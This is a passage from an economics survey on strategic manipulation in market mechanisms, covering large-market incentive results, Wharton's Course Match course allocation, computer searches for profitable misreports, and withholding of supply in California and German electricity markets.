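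A larger population can worsen incentives when everyone shares the same good. Jackson and Kremer consider a costly public project that people value differently. In a large population, one report has almost no effect on whether the project goes ahead, so each person reports whatever minimises their own payment. The only workable rule is then a uniform charge. If nobody may end up worse off, that charge cannot exceed the project's value to the person who values it least, and in the limit the project is never built. Markets for private goods avoid this problem because an agent's report still determines what that agent receives.

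Jackson and Kremer derive this from a more general theorem, a near-converse of the result that envy-free mechanisms are SP-L. If a rule treats identical agents alike and a mechanism can approximately carry it out in large economies, even when agents learn more about general conditions than the designer expected, the rule must be nearly envy-free. Otherwise, an agent who envied another could get almost the same bundle by copying the other's report.

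### Collusion

Agents who coordinate their reports have as much influence as one agent with their combined budget. If all ten agents like A agree to report a weight of 0.583, the prices are the same as when A misreported in the two-agent market, and each of them gains 3.8 percent. In a large market, each member's gain is roughly proportional to the square of the group's share of the agents of its type, so two colluding agents out of ten gain only about 0.09 percent each, around four times what one could gain alone. If ten agents out of 100 collude, each gains no more than one agent out of ten could gain alone.

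Chen and colleagues prove that a coalition can increase its utility by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s), where s is the largest share of any good that the coalition receives. A coalition with 10 percent of a good can therefore gain at most about 11 percent, and one with half can at most double its utility. The ten agents like A receive 75 percent of all x, so their bound is a factor of 4, but they gain only 3.8 percent.

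Such an agreement is also hard to maintain. If nine of the ten members report 0.583 and the tenth reports truthfully, the tenth gets a utility of 0.622, compared with 0.592 if it had kept to the agreement. It benefits from the low price of x without distorting its own purchases. Every member has the same incentive to defect, so the group needs some way to detect and punish defection.

Green finds in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* that this becomes difficult when many firms compete over time, because the others need extraordinarily precise information to detect and police a single firm's behavior. In the example, one defector raises the price of x from 0.833 to 0.850. The others might notice the increase if nothing else changed, but not if demand varied from round to round. A small group of friends who can see one another's reports would have less trouble, though their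 combined share may be too small for them to gain much.

### How quickly double auctions converge

The number of traders is a good measure of market size in a double auction where each trader buys or sells one unit, since nobody can have a large share. Watt illustrates this with a simpler auction in which N buyers each want one unit and fewer than N units are for sale. The buyers' values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A buyer who changes its bid can move the price only between two neighbouring values of the other buyers. The average gap between neighbouring values is 1/N, or 0.01 with 100 buyers.

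Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) found the same rate for double auctions. According to Watt, they showed that the most a trader can gain by misreporting and the gap between the trader's best bid and true value are both at most proportional to 1/N. Their result requires that values and costs be independent and that no part of their possible range be too unlikely.

The loss to the market as a whole shrinks even faster. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) showed that with m traders on each side, misreporting destroys a share of the possible gains from trade that is at most proportional to 1/m². When buyers bid slightly too little and sellers ask slightly too much, a trade fails only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by less than the two distortions combined. The distortions are proportional to 1/m, so only about 1/m of trades are at risk, and each is worth at most about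 1/m. Doubling the number of traders therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter, which explains why a market with six buyers and six sellers can already be within one percent of full efficiency.

The calculation would change if some traders dealt in many units. A seller of 100 units that raises the price by a cent gains a dollar, so it has more reason to hold back a unit than a seller with only one.

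### When everyone acts strategically

These limits on individual gains do not measure how good the outcome is when all agents choose their best reports at once. In one equilibrium of the market with ten agents like A and ten like B, the two types report weights of about 0.74 and 0.26 on x. Each agent loses about 0.024 percent compared with truthful reporting, whereas A and B lost 3 percent when they were alone.

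Other markets have much worse equilibria. Cole and Tao describe a "bullying" equilibrium in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $100 to bidder A and $1 to bidder B, but A bids nothing and B bids $100. B wins the item for free, even though A values it a hundred times as much. A could win only by paying $100, the item's full value to A, so A has no reason to change its bid.

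The same thing can happen with 1,000 items and 1,000 bidders of each kind. It works only because the number of items matches the number of low-value bidders. If one item were missing, the 999 winners would each pay $100 for something worth $1 to them. Bidders who are unsure how many items are for sale therefore have good reason not to bid this way.

Cole and Tao use this uncertainty to define a large auction as one in which no particular number of copies of any good is very likely. They prove that if goods are gross substitutes and each bidder wants only a limited number of items, the worst equilibrium approaches full efficiency as the auction grows. They also point out that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

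*On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (Babaioff, Lucier and colleagues, 2013) gives a guarantee that holds for markets of any size. In a competitive-equilibrium auction for indivisible goods that are gross substitutes, every equilibrium achieves at least a quarter of the greatest possible total value, provided that no bidder risks paying more than their items are worth. If bidders risk paying up to twice what their items are worth, the guarantee falls to a sixth. Cole and Tao note that an ascending auction can lose half the total value even when bidders take no such risks. They also note that copying all the bidders and items does not remove the worst examples, and in these auctions uncertainty about supply matters as much as the number of bidders.

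Utilities in a token market have no common unit, so for Fisher markets Cole and Tao also compare outcomes by the budget-weighted product of utilities, which the Eisenberg–Gale program maximises. They show that the loss from strategic reporting tends to zero as the total budget grows relative to the largest single budget. The result assumes that goods are gross substitutes, that doubling a bundle doubles its utility, and that the range of goods does not keep expanding with the number of agents. The last condition rules out markets like the one with 1,000 separate pairs, where every agent would still lose 3 percent if all of them misreported as A and B did.

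### Mechanisms designed for large markets

Córdoba and Hammond (1998), in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, explain why it is difficult to avoid these problems with a mechanism that is exactly strategy-proof and becomes efficient as the market grows. Barberà and Jackson had shown that, under some further conditions on fairness and on how agents can affect one another, strategy-proof exchange must use proportions that the designer fixes in advance. These proportions cannot adjust to how much of each good agents want, so the result remains inefficient even in the limit.

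Córdoba and Hammond relax two of these conditions, including the requirement that the mechanism treat all agents alike. They set one agent aside to absorb any imbalance between supply and demand and divide the rest into two groups. Each group trades at prices that the centre calculates from the other group's reports, so no agent in either group can affect the prices it faces. Small transaction fees make it likely that the agent set aside is not made worse off. As the economy grows, the outcome approaches a competitive equilibrium for everyone else, and the probability that anyone can gain by misreporting tends to zero.

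This mechanism uses only what agents report. Córdoba and Hammond contrast it with earlier mechanisms that rely on prior information about how characteristics are distributed in the population, such as the one in Mas-Colell and Vives's *Implementation in Economies with a Continuum of Agents* (1993). Córdoba and Hammond doubt that a designer would have this information when each agent's characteristics are private.

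Another problem is that market-clearing prices may not exist when goods are indivisible. For markets that use ordinary money, Milgrom and Watt's *A Walrasian mechanism with markups for nonconvex markets* proposes charging consumers a fixed percentage more than producers receive. With this markup, an equilibrium still exists. The allocation is feasible and envy-free, the mechanism runs no deficit, and the incentive to misreport disappears as the market grows.

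*Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, 2026) is the most recent advance in allocation without money. It addresses the problem in the earlier four-course example, where the lotteries fitted the supply on average but could not be carried out together.

Their solution is to hold a single lottery over complete allocations, each feasible. They prove that at least one such lottery is always envy-free and Pareto optimal ex ante. Prices can support it, but they are personalised prices for the whole allocation, known as Lindahl prices, rather than one list that everyone faces.

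The mechanism they propose works as follows.

1. Before collecting reports, the designer specifies a limiting economy: the share of agents of each type and the supply of each good per agent.
2. The designer chooses an envy-free and Pareto optimal allocation for that economy as a target, along with a positive weight for each type such that the target maximises the weighted sum of utilities.
3. Once the agents have reported, the centre finds the feasible allocations that maximise the same weighted sum for the actual market.
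4. Among all lotteries over those allocations, it chooses the one that comes closest to the target.

Since every weight is positive, the result is always Pareto optimal for the reported preferences. An agent can gain at most C(e + 1/N) by misreporting, where N is the number of agents, C is a constant, and e is the distance between the reported economy, including the agent's truthful report, and the limiting economy. The same bound applies to how much any agent can envy another. Both bounds hold once N is large enough and e is small enough.

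This guarantee applies to the reports that the other agents actually make, whereas SP-L averages over the reports they might make. The guarantee holds even if some reports are false, as long as the overall mix is close to the one the designer specified. Even an agent who knew every other report would then have little to gain from misreporting.

In return, the designer must know the population in advance. If agents are a random sample from the population the designer assumed, the reported shares will probably be close enough to the assumed shares in a large market. With 10,000 agents, the chance that the total distance between them exceeds 0.05 is at most 4 percent. But if the designer assumed the wrong population, e does not shrink as more agents join. The allocation remains Pareto optimal, but the formula no longer ensures that envy and the gain from misreporting become small.

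The constant C can also be large. In the proof, it grows as the rarest type becomes rarer, because a small error in the number of such agents greatly changes what each of them receives. A university that distinguished thousands of types of student might therefore need very many students before the guarantee was useful.

Echenique and colleagues describe related work by Citanna and Tvede (October 2026), who independently combined fair lotteries with approximate truthfulness in pseudo-markets for indivisible goods. Citanna and Tvede let agents start with goods of their own and judge fairness by comparing trades. Their argument relies on the best allocation usually being unique, whereas Echenique and colleagues allow for ties and calculate explicit limits on the gains.

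## What happened when universities allocated courses this way

Business schools have used approximate equal-budget equilibrium to allocate course seats since 2013, when the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania replaced a points auction with a system called Course Match. Seats in popular courses went to more students, and student satisfaction rose. In tests of a later algorithm, a few students at one school could gain by misreporting their preferences. After the algorithm's designers added a stricter condition on envy, those students could no longer gain this way.

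### Why course seats are a hard test

Course seats are indivisible, and students care about their whole schedules. A student may want a course on venture capital only if they also get one on entrepreneurship, or may want either but not both. Some courses meet at the same time. Wharton has about 1,700 MBA students and up to 350 courses each semester. There are more than 42 billion ways to choose five courses from 350, so no student can rank every schedule.

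Schools don't want students to buy seats with money, so students bid with tokens instead. Leftover tokens are worthless, so a student has no reason to save any, unlike a bidder who keeps whatever money they don't spend.

A simple alternative is to let students choose entire schedules one after another in random order. This is strategy-proof and, if nobody is indifferent between schedules, Pareto optimal. However, the first student gets their favorite feasible schedule and the last gets whatever remains. Approximate equal-budget equilibrium gives up exact strategy-proofness for a more equal result.

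### The auction and the draft

In Wharton's old auction, students bid points for seats over several rounds. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) explains why truthful bidding was a poor strategy. A student who expected a course to have a price of zero did best to bid very little for it and save points for other courses. If the price turned out to be higher than the bid, the student lost the seat. Mistakes like this could leave a student with plenty of points and no courses.

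Harvard Business School's draft, which gives each student one course per round, is fairer than letting students choose whole schedules in order. Budish and Cantillon (2012) studied the draft using theory and field data, and found that students' misreporting made it less efficient. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) cites the same study as evidence that the draft's results remain fairly efficient despite the misreporting.

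### How Course Match finds an allocation

Course Match turns Budish's approximate equilibrium, with its slightly unequal budgets and small clearing error, into a procedure that a school can run.

1. Students score each course from 0 to 100. They can also add or subtract up to 200 points for taking two particular courses together. The value of a schedule is the sum of these numbers, weighted by credits. The website shows students their highest-scoring schedules so that they can correct their scores.
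2. The centre assigns token budgets. Second-year students get 5,000 tokens plus a random supplement of 0.1, 0.2 and so on, which reaches 80 if there are 800 of them. First-year students get less.
3. The computer starts with random prices, finds each student's best affordable schedule and compares demand with supply. It then tries about 50 new sets of prices. Some change every price in proportion to the gap in that course, while others change only a few prices. The computer moves to the set with the smallest error, even if that error is larger than the current one, but never returns to an allocation it has already tried. After five steps without improvement, it starts again from new random prices.
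4. The best prices found may still leave some courses too full. The computer raises the price of the most overfull course until half of the excess is gone, and repeats this until every course is within its limit.
5. This usually leaves empty seats in courses with positive prices. Students take turns to spend up to 10 percent more than their original budgets, but they can add only courses with empty seats. Second-year students go first, and within each year those with the smallest supplements go first.

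Keeping budgets close together limits envy. Suppose budgets lie between 1 and 1.25 and nobody takes more than five courses. Each schedule costs at most 1.25, and its most expensive course accounts for at least a fifth of its cost, so the others cost at most 1 in total. Any student could have afforded those. If one student envies another's schedule, removing its most expensive course is therefore enough to end the envy.

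In spring 2014, there were 351 courses and no student could take more than eight. Budish's bound guarantees that some set of prices has a squared error of at most 1,404, equivalent to a gap of two seats in every course. The average search got below that error after 21 steps. Over 48 hours, seven servers tried 2 million sets of prices and computed a student's best schedule 4.5 billion times. In more than 95 percent of the searches, the error rose at least once before the search reached its best result.

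The table follows the solution that Wharton's administrators selected. Its last column shows the value of empty seats in courses with positive prices, as a share of the value of all seats.

| Stage | Squared error | Seats over or under the limit | Value of empty seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the price search | 103 | 42 | 0.54% |
| After removing excess demand | 202 | 86 | 1.13% |
| After the extra spending | 17 | 13 | 0.02% |

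Wharton then changed some courses at the last minute and had to run the search again with less time. In the new solution, the empty seats were worth 0.07 percent of the total.

### Wharton before and after

Budish, Cachon and colleagues compared the last year of the auction, 2012–13, with the first year of Course Match. The 20 highest-priced courses had about as many seats as there were second-year students. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the total prices of students' schedules were, with 0 meaning that all schedules had the same price.

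| Measure | Auction | Course Match |
|---|---|---|
| Second-years with none of the 20 most expensive courses, fall | 32% | 13% |
| Second-years with three or more of them, fall | 5% | 0% |
| Second-years with none of them, spring | 54% | 32% |
| Gini coefficient for second-years, fall | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Gini coefficient for second-years, spring | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Students rating the system's effectiveness 6 or 7 out of 7 | 24% | 53% |
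| Students rating satisfaction with their schedule 6 or 7 | 45% | 64% |
| Students rating the system's fairness 6 or 7 | 28% | 65% |

These are large changes, but there was no control group, and the students and courses differed between the two years. The auction's effectiveness rating had also been falling. In 2010, 43 percent of students gave the auction a 6 or 7. Course Match's first result was 29 points above the auction's worst year but only 10 points above 2010.

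The price-based measures are less direct evidence than the surveys. A student who prefers unpopular courses may get a perfect schedule whose courses all have a price of zero, yet this student counts as poor in the Gini coefficient. Budish, Cachon and colleagues wanted to compare envy under the two systems but could not calculate it for the auction, because students' bids did not reveal their true preferences. They also designed the system they were evaluating, and disclosed that Othman and a research lab overseen by Budish might receive royalties if Wharton sold it.

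### A faster algorithm

Course Match needed two days to find one allocation, so nobody could run it thousands of times to look for profitable misreports. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm fast enough for such tests. The company Cognomos, of which Budish and Othman are founding directors, now uses a version of it commercially.

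The algorithm starts with every price at zero. At each step, it searches for small changes to students' budgets that would bring demand as close as possible to supply. If a gap remains, it raises the prices of overfull courses, lowers those of underfilled ones, and repeats the step. Adjusting budgets is useful near the end of the search because a new price can affect everyone who wants the course, while a slightly different budget may move just one student to another schedule.

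In their tests, students started with random budgets between 1.01 and 1.03, and the algorithm could change each budget by up to 0.01. It matched demand and supply exactly in every real case they tried, and a laptop could solve even the largest in less than an hour. An exact match makes the last two steps of Course Match unnecessary. In ten of 12 cases, total reported utility, weighted by budgets, was up to 11 percent higher than under Course Match without its final step. In the other two, it was up to 1 percent lower.

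However, a student's budget now depended partly on that student's report. To limit students' opportunities to gain by misreporting, Budish, Gao and colleagues required the result to be envy-free but for tie-breaking, based on students' budgets before the adjustments. This makes the mechanism strategy-proof in the large (SP-L), and they expected that to be enough in practice.

### The misreports a computer found

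Budish, Gao and colleagues tested this with a program that searches for profitable misreports. The program treats the preferences students submitted as their true ones. It changes a student's score for one course at a time, reruns the mechanism and keeps any change that helps the student. The researchers checked each promising misreport in 200 further runs. They also applied the program to the Harvard draft for comparison.

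The table shows how many students could gain, and their average gain in utility, if they knew everyone else's report but not the random budgets.

| School | No envy condition | Envy-free but for tie-breaking | Stricter condition | Harvard draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small business school, about 150 students | 1 (0.04%) | 0 | 1 (0.04%) | 66 (8.0%) |
| Ivy League business school, about 500 students | 21 (13.5%) | 15 (8.5%) | 1 (0.02%) | 107 (23.5%) |
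| Another business school, about 500 students | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 (26.3%) |

At the Ivy League school, 21 students are about 4 percent of the total, although Budish, Gao and colleagues give the share as about 7 percent. Even when students there knew only what kinds of reports were common, rather than exactly what others had reported, 20 could still gain without an envy condition, and 11 could gain under the ordinary envy condition.

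A simplified case shows how the ordinary condition could itself create an opportunity. Alice and Bob both want the last seat in a popular computer science course. Alice also wants to do independent research, which is free, has unlimited places, and is worth more to her than the computer science course. If Bob doesn't get the seat, he will want a cheap economics course that other students have already filled. The algorithm can avoid overfilling that course by giving Bob a larger budget than Alice, so that he gets the computer science seat.

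Alice prefers research alone to computer science alone, so she does not envy Bob. If she claims the opposite preference, she appears to envy him. The condition then prevents the algorithm from giving him the seat at her expense whenever her original budget was larger than his. The lie never hurts her, because research is free and she still gets to do it.

The stricter condition removes this advantage by comparing a student's schedule with every schedule that could be made from a lower-ranked student's courses and any free courses. Alice would rather have both computer science and research than research alone, so she is now protected even if she tells the truth. If the algorithm did not adjust the random budgets, the stricter condition would hold automatically, because a student with a larger budget could afford any of those schedules.

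Under this condition, the program found only two students in the three schools who could gain by misreporting, neither by more than 0.04 percent. Students might still gain from more complicated misreports than the program tried. Budish, Gao and colleagues do not know why the earlier problem arose mainly at one school, though they note that two of its courses cost more than some students' entire budgets.

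Results from courses may not carry over to other tasks. Wright and Vorobeychik (2015) adapted the equilibrium mechanism and the draft to forming teams and tested them on 17 students who had ranked one another. Budish, Gao and colleagues report that the equilibrium mechanism was easier to manipulate than the draft in that study.

### Whether one student can move a price

Wharton sensibly advised students to report their preferences truthfully, but it overstated the reason when it said that one student among about 1,600 could not change a price. When a course is exactly full, one more request can be enough to raise its price. In fall 2013, Wharton also had a group of required courses with ten or fewer seats each, where adding or removing a single student had a relatively large effect on enrolment.

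Budish, Gao and colleagues suggest how a student might exploit this. Suppose Alice wants the last seat in computer science, while Bob wants both that seat and a place in a cheap economics course that is full. If Alice pretends to want economics too, the price of economics may rise slightly. Bob may then not be able to afford both courses, and if he prefers economics, Alice gets the computer science seat. They consider such misreports plausible under the original mechanism, but its algorithm was too slow for them to check.

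The general guarantee behind SP-L doesn't help here because it requires far more students than possible types, and a type is a complete ranking of schedules. Even ten courses can form 1,024 sets, and the number of ways to rank them has more than 2,600 digits.

Students may also be able to gain without moving prices. In the last step of Course Match, they take turns claiming empty seats. Budish, Cachon and colleagues argue that this does not affect incentives in a large market, because empty seats become a negligible share of the total and a student could hardly predict which courses would have them. Budish, Gao and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the step is not known to be SP-L.

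The computer tests still support the practical advice. Even with more information than a real student would have, the program found almost no profitable misreports at two of the three schools, and almost none at the third under the stricter condition. These schools had at most about 500 students, so the tests do not directly cover Wharton.

### Honest mistakes

Even when a mechanism gives students no reason to lie, they can still describe their preferences inaccurately. Suppose a student has 5,000 tokens, course A costs 5,000, and courses B and C cost 2,500 each. The student's true scores are 90 for A, 60 for B and 50 for C, so B and C together are the better choice. If the student reports 90, 50 and 30, the order is correct but the differences are too large. The centre then buys A, and the student is worse off by the same amount however many students the school has.

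Budish and Kessler (2022), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested how serious such mistakes are. They studied people's real preferences for course schedules, which they inferred from choices between pairs of schedules. Laboratory experiments on markets usually give participants artificial preferences instead.

Participants in the experiment generally preferred the schedules they got from approximate equal-budget equilibrium to those from a points auction, and they envied one another less. Their reports were therefore accurate enough to produce some of the promised benefits, but reporting mistakes still did meaningful harm. Participants found it harder to report how strongly they preferred one course to another than which one they preferred. The experiment helped persuade Wharton to adopt the mechanism and influenced how it asks students for their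 preferences.

Designers have to balance how precisely students can report their preferences against the effort it takes. Wharton lets students adjust the value of pairs of courses but not of larger groups, because its designers thought the added complexity would outweigh the benefit. Even with this limit, the Course Match manual is 12 pages long, according to *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms*. Other schools let students rate courses with labels such as "favorite" and "good", then use a formula to turn the labels into numbers.

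The high satisfaction ratings at Wharton suggest that mistakes did not ruin the results, but the ratings do not show how much better the schedules could have been without those mistakes. The search for profitable misreports cannot show this either, because it assumes that each student's submitted preferences are accurate.

### Undergraduates with different priorities

Undergraduate colleges often give priority to older students or to those who need a course for their degree. *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* (Kornbluth and Kushnir, 2024) extends Budish's mechanism by setting a different price for each priority level. Each course has a cutoff level, and students above it can take the course for free, those at the cutoff pay the price, and those below cannot afford it.

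A single number for each course determines its price at every priority level. Suppose that every budget is below 1.25 and a course's number is 3. Students at the lowest level face a price of 3, and the price falls by 1.25 with each higher level, to a minimum of zero. With four levels, the prices are 3, 1.75, 0.5 and 0, so only students in the top two levels can afford the course. Because the computer still searches for one number per course, the limit on clearing error is the same as without priorities. The mechanism is also SP-L.

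Priorities can prevent a Pareto optimal result. If one student prefers course A but has priority in B, and another prefers B but has priority in A, each may get the course the other wants, and both would gain by swapping seats. Kornbluth and Kushnir's mechanism guarantees only that no Pareto improvement respects the priorities as fully as its allocation does.

A simulation using data on 6,023 students and 756 courses at a private university in spring 2018 compared the mechanism with a version of the usual system, in which students choose in order of seniority and departments reserve some seats. Under the new mechanism, the share of students who envied someone whose priority was equal or lower in every course fell by 8 percentage points, or almost 500 students. No student's envy exceeded a single course under the new mechanism, while 3 percent of students had envy exceeding a single course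 under the usual system.

Most students were equally satisfied with either schedule. Among third-year students, 21.3 percent preferred their schedule under the new mechanism and 12.4 percent preferred the usual system. First-year students were almost evenly divided, with 12.9 percent preferring the new mechanism and 13.7 percent the usual system. Older students as a group gained an average of 135 seats, which partly explains the difference.

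This was a simulation, not a field trial. The university had no record of students' preferences, so Kornbluth and Kushnir estimated them from enrolment data. They also assumed, rather than tested, that students would report their preferences truthfully and without mistakes. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* compares four other methods, none of which uses prices, on the fall 2024 computer science schedule at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

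## How market clearing counters artificial scarcity

Goods can be artificially scarce because owners hold some back, people claim free goods they hardly need, or a mechanism discards part of the supply. In a competitive equilibrium, nothing that anyone wants goes unused, and claiming a scarce good always uses up part of the claimant's budget. But this applies only to goods that owners offer for allocation, and an owner with a large share of the supply can gain by offering less.

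### Unused goods and casual claims

Any good left over in equilibrium has a price of zero. Anyone who wanted more of it could have taken it without giving up anything else, so nobody wants the leftover units.

An institution that fixes a price in advance cannot be sure that the whole supply will be used. If the price of x were 1.25 in the example with agents A and B, they would together buy only 0.8 units, and a fifth of the supply would go unused although both wanted more. Approximate equilibria can also leave a little of the supply unused, like the few empty seats in Wharton's priced courses.

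Prices also discourage people from claiming things they hardly need. Suppose 20 employees share ten parking spaces and ten window desks, and each space or desk can be split by time. Half of the employees value full-time parking at 9 and a full-time window desk at 1, and the other half have the opposite values. If both are free, everyone has a reason to claim both. An equal division then gives each employee half-time use of a space and a desk, worth 5 in total. If each employee instead has a budget of one token, the equilibrium price of full-time use is one token for either good. Each employee buys the one they value more, which is worth 9 to them.

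This works only if the tokens have another use. If parking were the only good, leftover tokens would be worthless, so even someone who rarely drove would spend the whole budget on parking. Everyone would again get half-time use of a space.

### Owners who hold back supply

In a token market, the centre owns the goods and has no use for the tokens it collects, so it gains nothing from a high price. By contrast, owners who sell their goods for money, or trade them for other goods, can gain by offering less. Agents in a token market can still move prices by understating their demand, as agent A did, but the goods they leave go to someone else.

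Suppose n sellers each have 80 units that cost them nothing to supply. If they offer Q units in total, the market-clearing price is 100 − Q/n dollars, so demand grows in proportion to the number of sellers. If everyone sells everything, the price is $20 and each seller earns $1,600. If one seller offers only q units while the others still sell all of theirs, the price becomes 20 + (80 − q)/n dollars, and that seller's revenue is q times the price. Their revenue is highest when q is 10n + 40 or 80, whichever is lower.

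| Sellers | Best quantity to offer | Price | Seller's revenue | Gain over selling everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $50.00 | $2,500 | 56% |
| 2 | 60 | $30.00 | $1,800 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 70 | $23.33 | $1,633 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 80 | $20.00 | $1,600 | 0 |

A single seller gains $900 by withholding 30 units, but buyers lose $1,950. The $1,050 difference is what the unsold units would have been worth to the buyers.

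Sellers have no incentive to withhold once there are four of them. With n sellers, holding back one unit costs a seller the $20 it would have earned on that unit and raises the price of each of its nearly 80 other units by 1/n dollars. With four or more sellers, the higher price brings in less than $20. The result is the same if all the sellers choose their quantities strategically. Two sellers would then offer about 67 units each and three would offer 75 each, but four would each offer all 80. Market clearing therefore prevents withholding only when the market is large enough, although here four sellers are enough.

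The number of sellers needed to remove the incentive to withhold depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. When everyone sells everything in this example, a 1 percent rise in price reduces demand by 0.25 percent, so the elasticity of demand is 0.25. If the other sellers cannot increase their output, a seller gains by withholding only if its share of sales is greater than this elasticity. Each of three equal sellers has a share of 0.33 and so gains by withholding, but with four the share falls to 0.25 and the incentive disappears. If the elasticity were 0.05, it would take 20 equal sellers.

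Makowski and Ostroy (1992), in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*, distinguish markets where nobody can move prices from those where agents merely follow a rule to treat prices as given. The economist Oskar Lange had proposed such a rule for the managers of socialist firms. Makowski and Ostroy point out that a sole producer who follows the rule may earn no profit, but could earn a good deal by "artificially restricting supply". A competitive-equilibrium mechanism imposes the same rule by carrying out trades at the equilibrium prices, but it can do so only for the goods that owners declare.

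They also show that when nobody can move prices, each agent receives the full value of what it adds to the economy. A single seller who offers all 80 units creates $4,800 of value for buyers and receives $1,600. With 100 sellers, one seller's 80 units add $1,632 of value, so a price taker receives almost all of it.

### Hiding or destroying one's own goods

*Manipulation of market equilibrium via endowments* (Lahiri, 2008) describes Andrew Postlewaite's 1979 theorem that, in exchange economies, any mechanism that is Pareto optimal and individually rational gives some agent, in some economy, a reason to withhold or destroy part of its endowment (its initial holdings). This parallels Hurwicz's theorem about misreported preferences.

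In one of Lahiri's examples, with numbers filled in, agent 1 owns six units of a good and agent 2 owns none. Both value their first two units at $5 each and any further units at $1 each. Six units are enough for both to have two with some left over, so the price is $1. Agent 1 ends up with goods and money worth $14, and agent 2 gains $8 from trade.

If agent 1 destroys three units, the remaining three are not enough to give each agent two. The price rises to $5, agent 1 ends up with $15, and agent 2 gains nothing. Agent 1 does better still by hiding the three units and using them later, which leaves it with between $18 and $22, depending on how the mechanism divides the other three.

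Lahiri considers this kind of manipulation more likely than misreporting preferences, which may require an agent to know everyone else's preferences and holdings. For example, people often conceal income and assets from tax authorities. Withholding is also simpler because a seller knows that a smaller supply will usually raise the price, whereas agent A had to work out whether to overstate or understate its interest in x. Lahiri adds that, according to earlier research, the effect is very small in competitive economies, as the seller example would suggest.

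Some rules remove the incentive to destroy goods but not the incentive to hide them. Suppose agent 2 owns two units and values the first at $1 and the second at $0.50, while agent 1 would value each at $2. A rule that gives agent 1 all the gains from trade would transfer both units to agent 1 and pay agent 2 $1.50. Agent 2 would gain nothing by destroying a unit. But if it hides one, it receives $1 for the other and keeps a unit worth $1, for a total of $2. The hidden unit then stays with agent 2, who values it half as much as agent 1 does. For indivisible goods, Lahiri cites a result by Atlamaz and Klaus (2007) that, in general, no exchange rule is both efficient and safe from manipulation through endowments.

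Token markets avoid these problems as long as the centre owns everything being allocated, but the problems return if participants are allowed to contribute goods in exchange for tokens.

### Evidence from electricity markets

Electricity is unusually vulnerable to withholding. It is expensive to store, and most customers do not see hourly prices, so demand hardly responds to price in the short run. When demand is high, rival power plants may already be running at full capacity, leaving them unable to produce much more. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) note in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* that under these conditions even firms with very small market shares can have significant power over prices.

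California is the best-known case. In 1998 and 1999 its utilities sold most of their gas-fired plants to five companies, each of which then owned between 6 and 9 percent of the generating capacity in the state grid operator's area. Wholesale spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. Borenstein and colleagues estimated what each plant cost to run and calculated what the price would have been if every firm had acted as a price taker. They attributed 21 percent of the increase to higher production costs, 20 percent to the extra profits that efficient plants would have earned even under competition, and 59 percent to market power. The market power figure may include the effects of confusion and poor market design, because the method captures every departure from competitive prices.

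Joskow and Kahn (2002), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market*, also looked for the withheld power itself. They first calculated when withholding would be profitable. In their example, a company has 3,000 megawatts of capacity and costs of about $55 per megawatt-hour, and the competitive price is $60. If it shuts down half its capacity when demand is high, the price rises by $36 and the company earns about $43,000 more per hour. At lower demand, the price rises by only $3 and the company earns $3,000 less per hour than if it had not withheld.

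The average price in June 2000 was $120, but they estimated that the competitive price was at most $75, even with the highest pollution-permit cost they considered. They then examined 96 hours that month when prices were high enough for almost every gas-fired plant to run profitably. In southern California, the plants they studied could produce 11,308 megawatts but averaged only 7,394. The grid operator's need for reserves could explain at most 1,326 megawatts of the gap, leaving nearly 2,600 unexplained.

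Breakdowns might account for some of this. If we count only plants that were producing some power in that hour, the June gap falls to 1,770 megawatts, not far above the need for reserves. In August, the same test leaves no unexplained gap. The evidence therefore depends partly on whether the idle plants had really broken down. Joskow and Kahn argue that the test is too strict, because a company that wants to raise prices can shut a plant down and report it as unavailable. Southern California Edison, a large buyer of electricity, commissioned the research behind their paper.

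One company's behaviour supports their interpretation. Duke Energy ran its southern plants at 94 percent of capacity in those hours, while the other three owners there averaged 63 percent. Duke had apparently sold about 90 percent of its potential output in advance, so it had little to gain from a higher price. Similarly, in the seller example, even a single seller would produce all 80 units if it had already sold 60 or more at a fixed price, because a higher market price would benefit only the rest.

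The crisis continued until about June 2001, but these studies stop in the autumn of 2000. Joskow and Kahn explain that the later months are hard to analyse because gas shortages, plant outages and the utilities' financial problems had disrupted the market.

More recently, Xu, Sánchez Canales and colleagues (2025, *Market power abuse in wholesale electricity markets*) studied 40 German coal and gas units from 2019 to 2024. For each hour, they estimated whether a price-taking owner would have run the unit and how much the owner could gain by not running it. The probability that a unit was withheld rose by about 1 percent for each additional euro of net profit per megawatt withheld.

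They also found the opposite behaviour. A company that has sold more in advance than it produces in a given hour must buy the difference, so it benefits from a low price. In such hours, companies were more likely to run units at a loss, and the probability rose by 0.3 percent for each euro of net profit from doing so. Breakdowns are less able to explain this pattern, because they should not depend on a company's financial interests. But the estimates depend on assumptions about the companies' costs and advance sales, and data on advance sales are not public.

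High prices alone are not evidence of withholding. In November and December 2024, German electricity prices rose above €900 per megawatt-hour when there was little wind or sun, compared with an average of about €79 that year. Germany's energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), reports that neither its own investigation nor the federal cartel office's found abusive withholding, although the regulator was still examining some matters. The cartel office checked whether the five largest producers had used the plants they reported as available and whether their other plants were truly unavailable. In the evening peaks it examined, the producers' unused available capacity averaged only 170 megawatts in November and 410 in December.

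Companies can still withhold supply. In a separate report on market power, Germany's cartel office (the Bundeskartellamt) found that the energy company RWE can systematically predict when Germany will be unable to meet demand without RWE's plants.

### A truthful mechanism that discards goods

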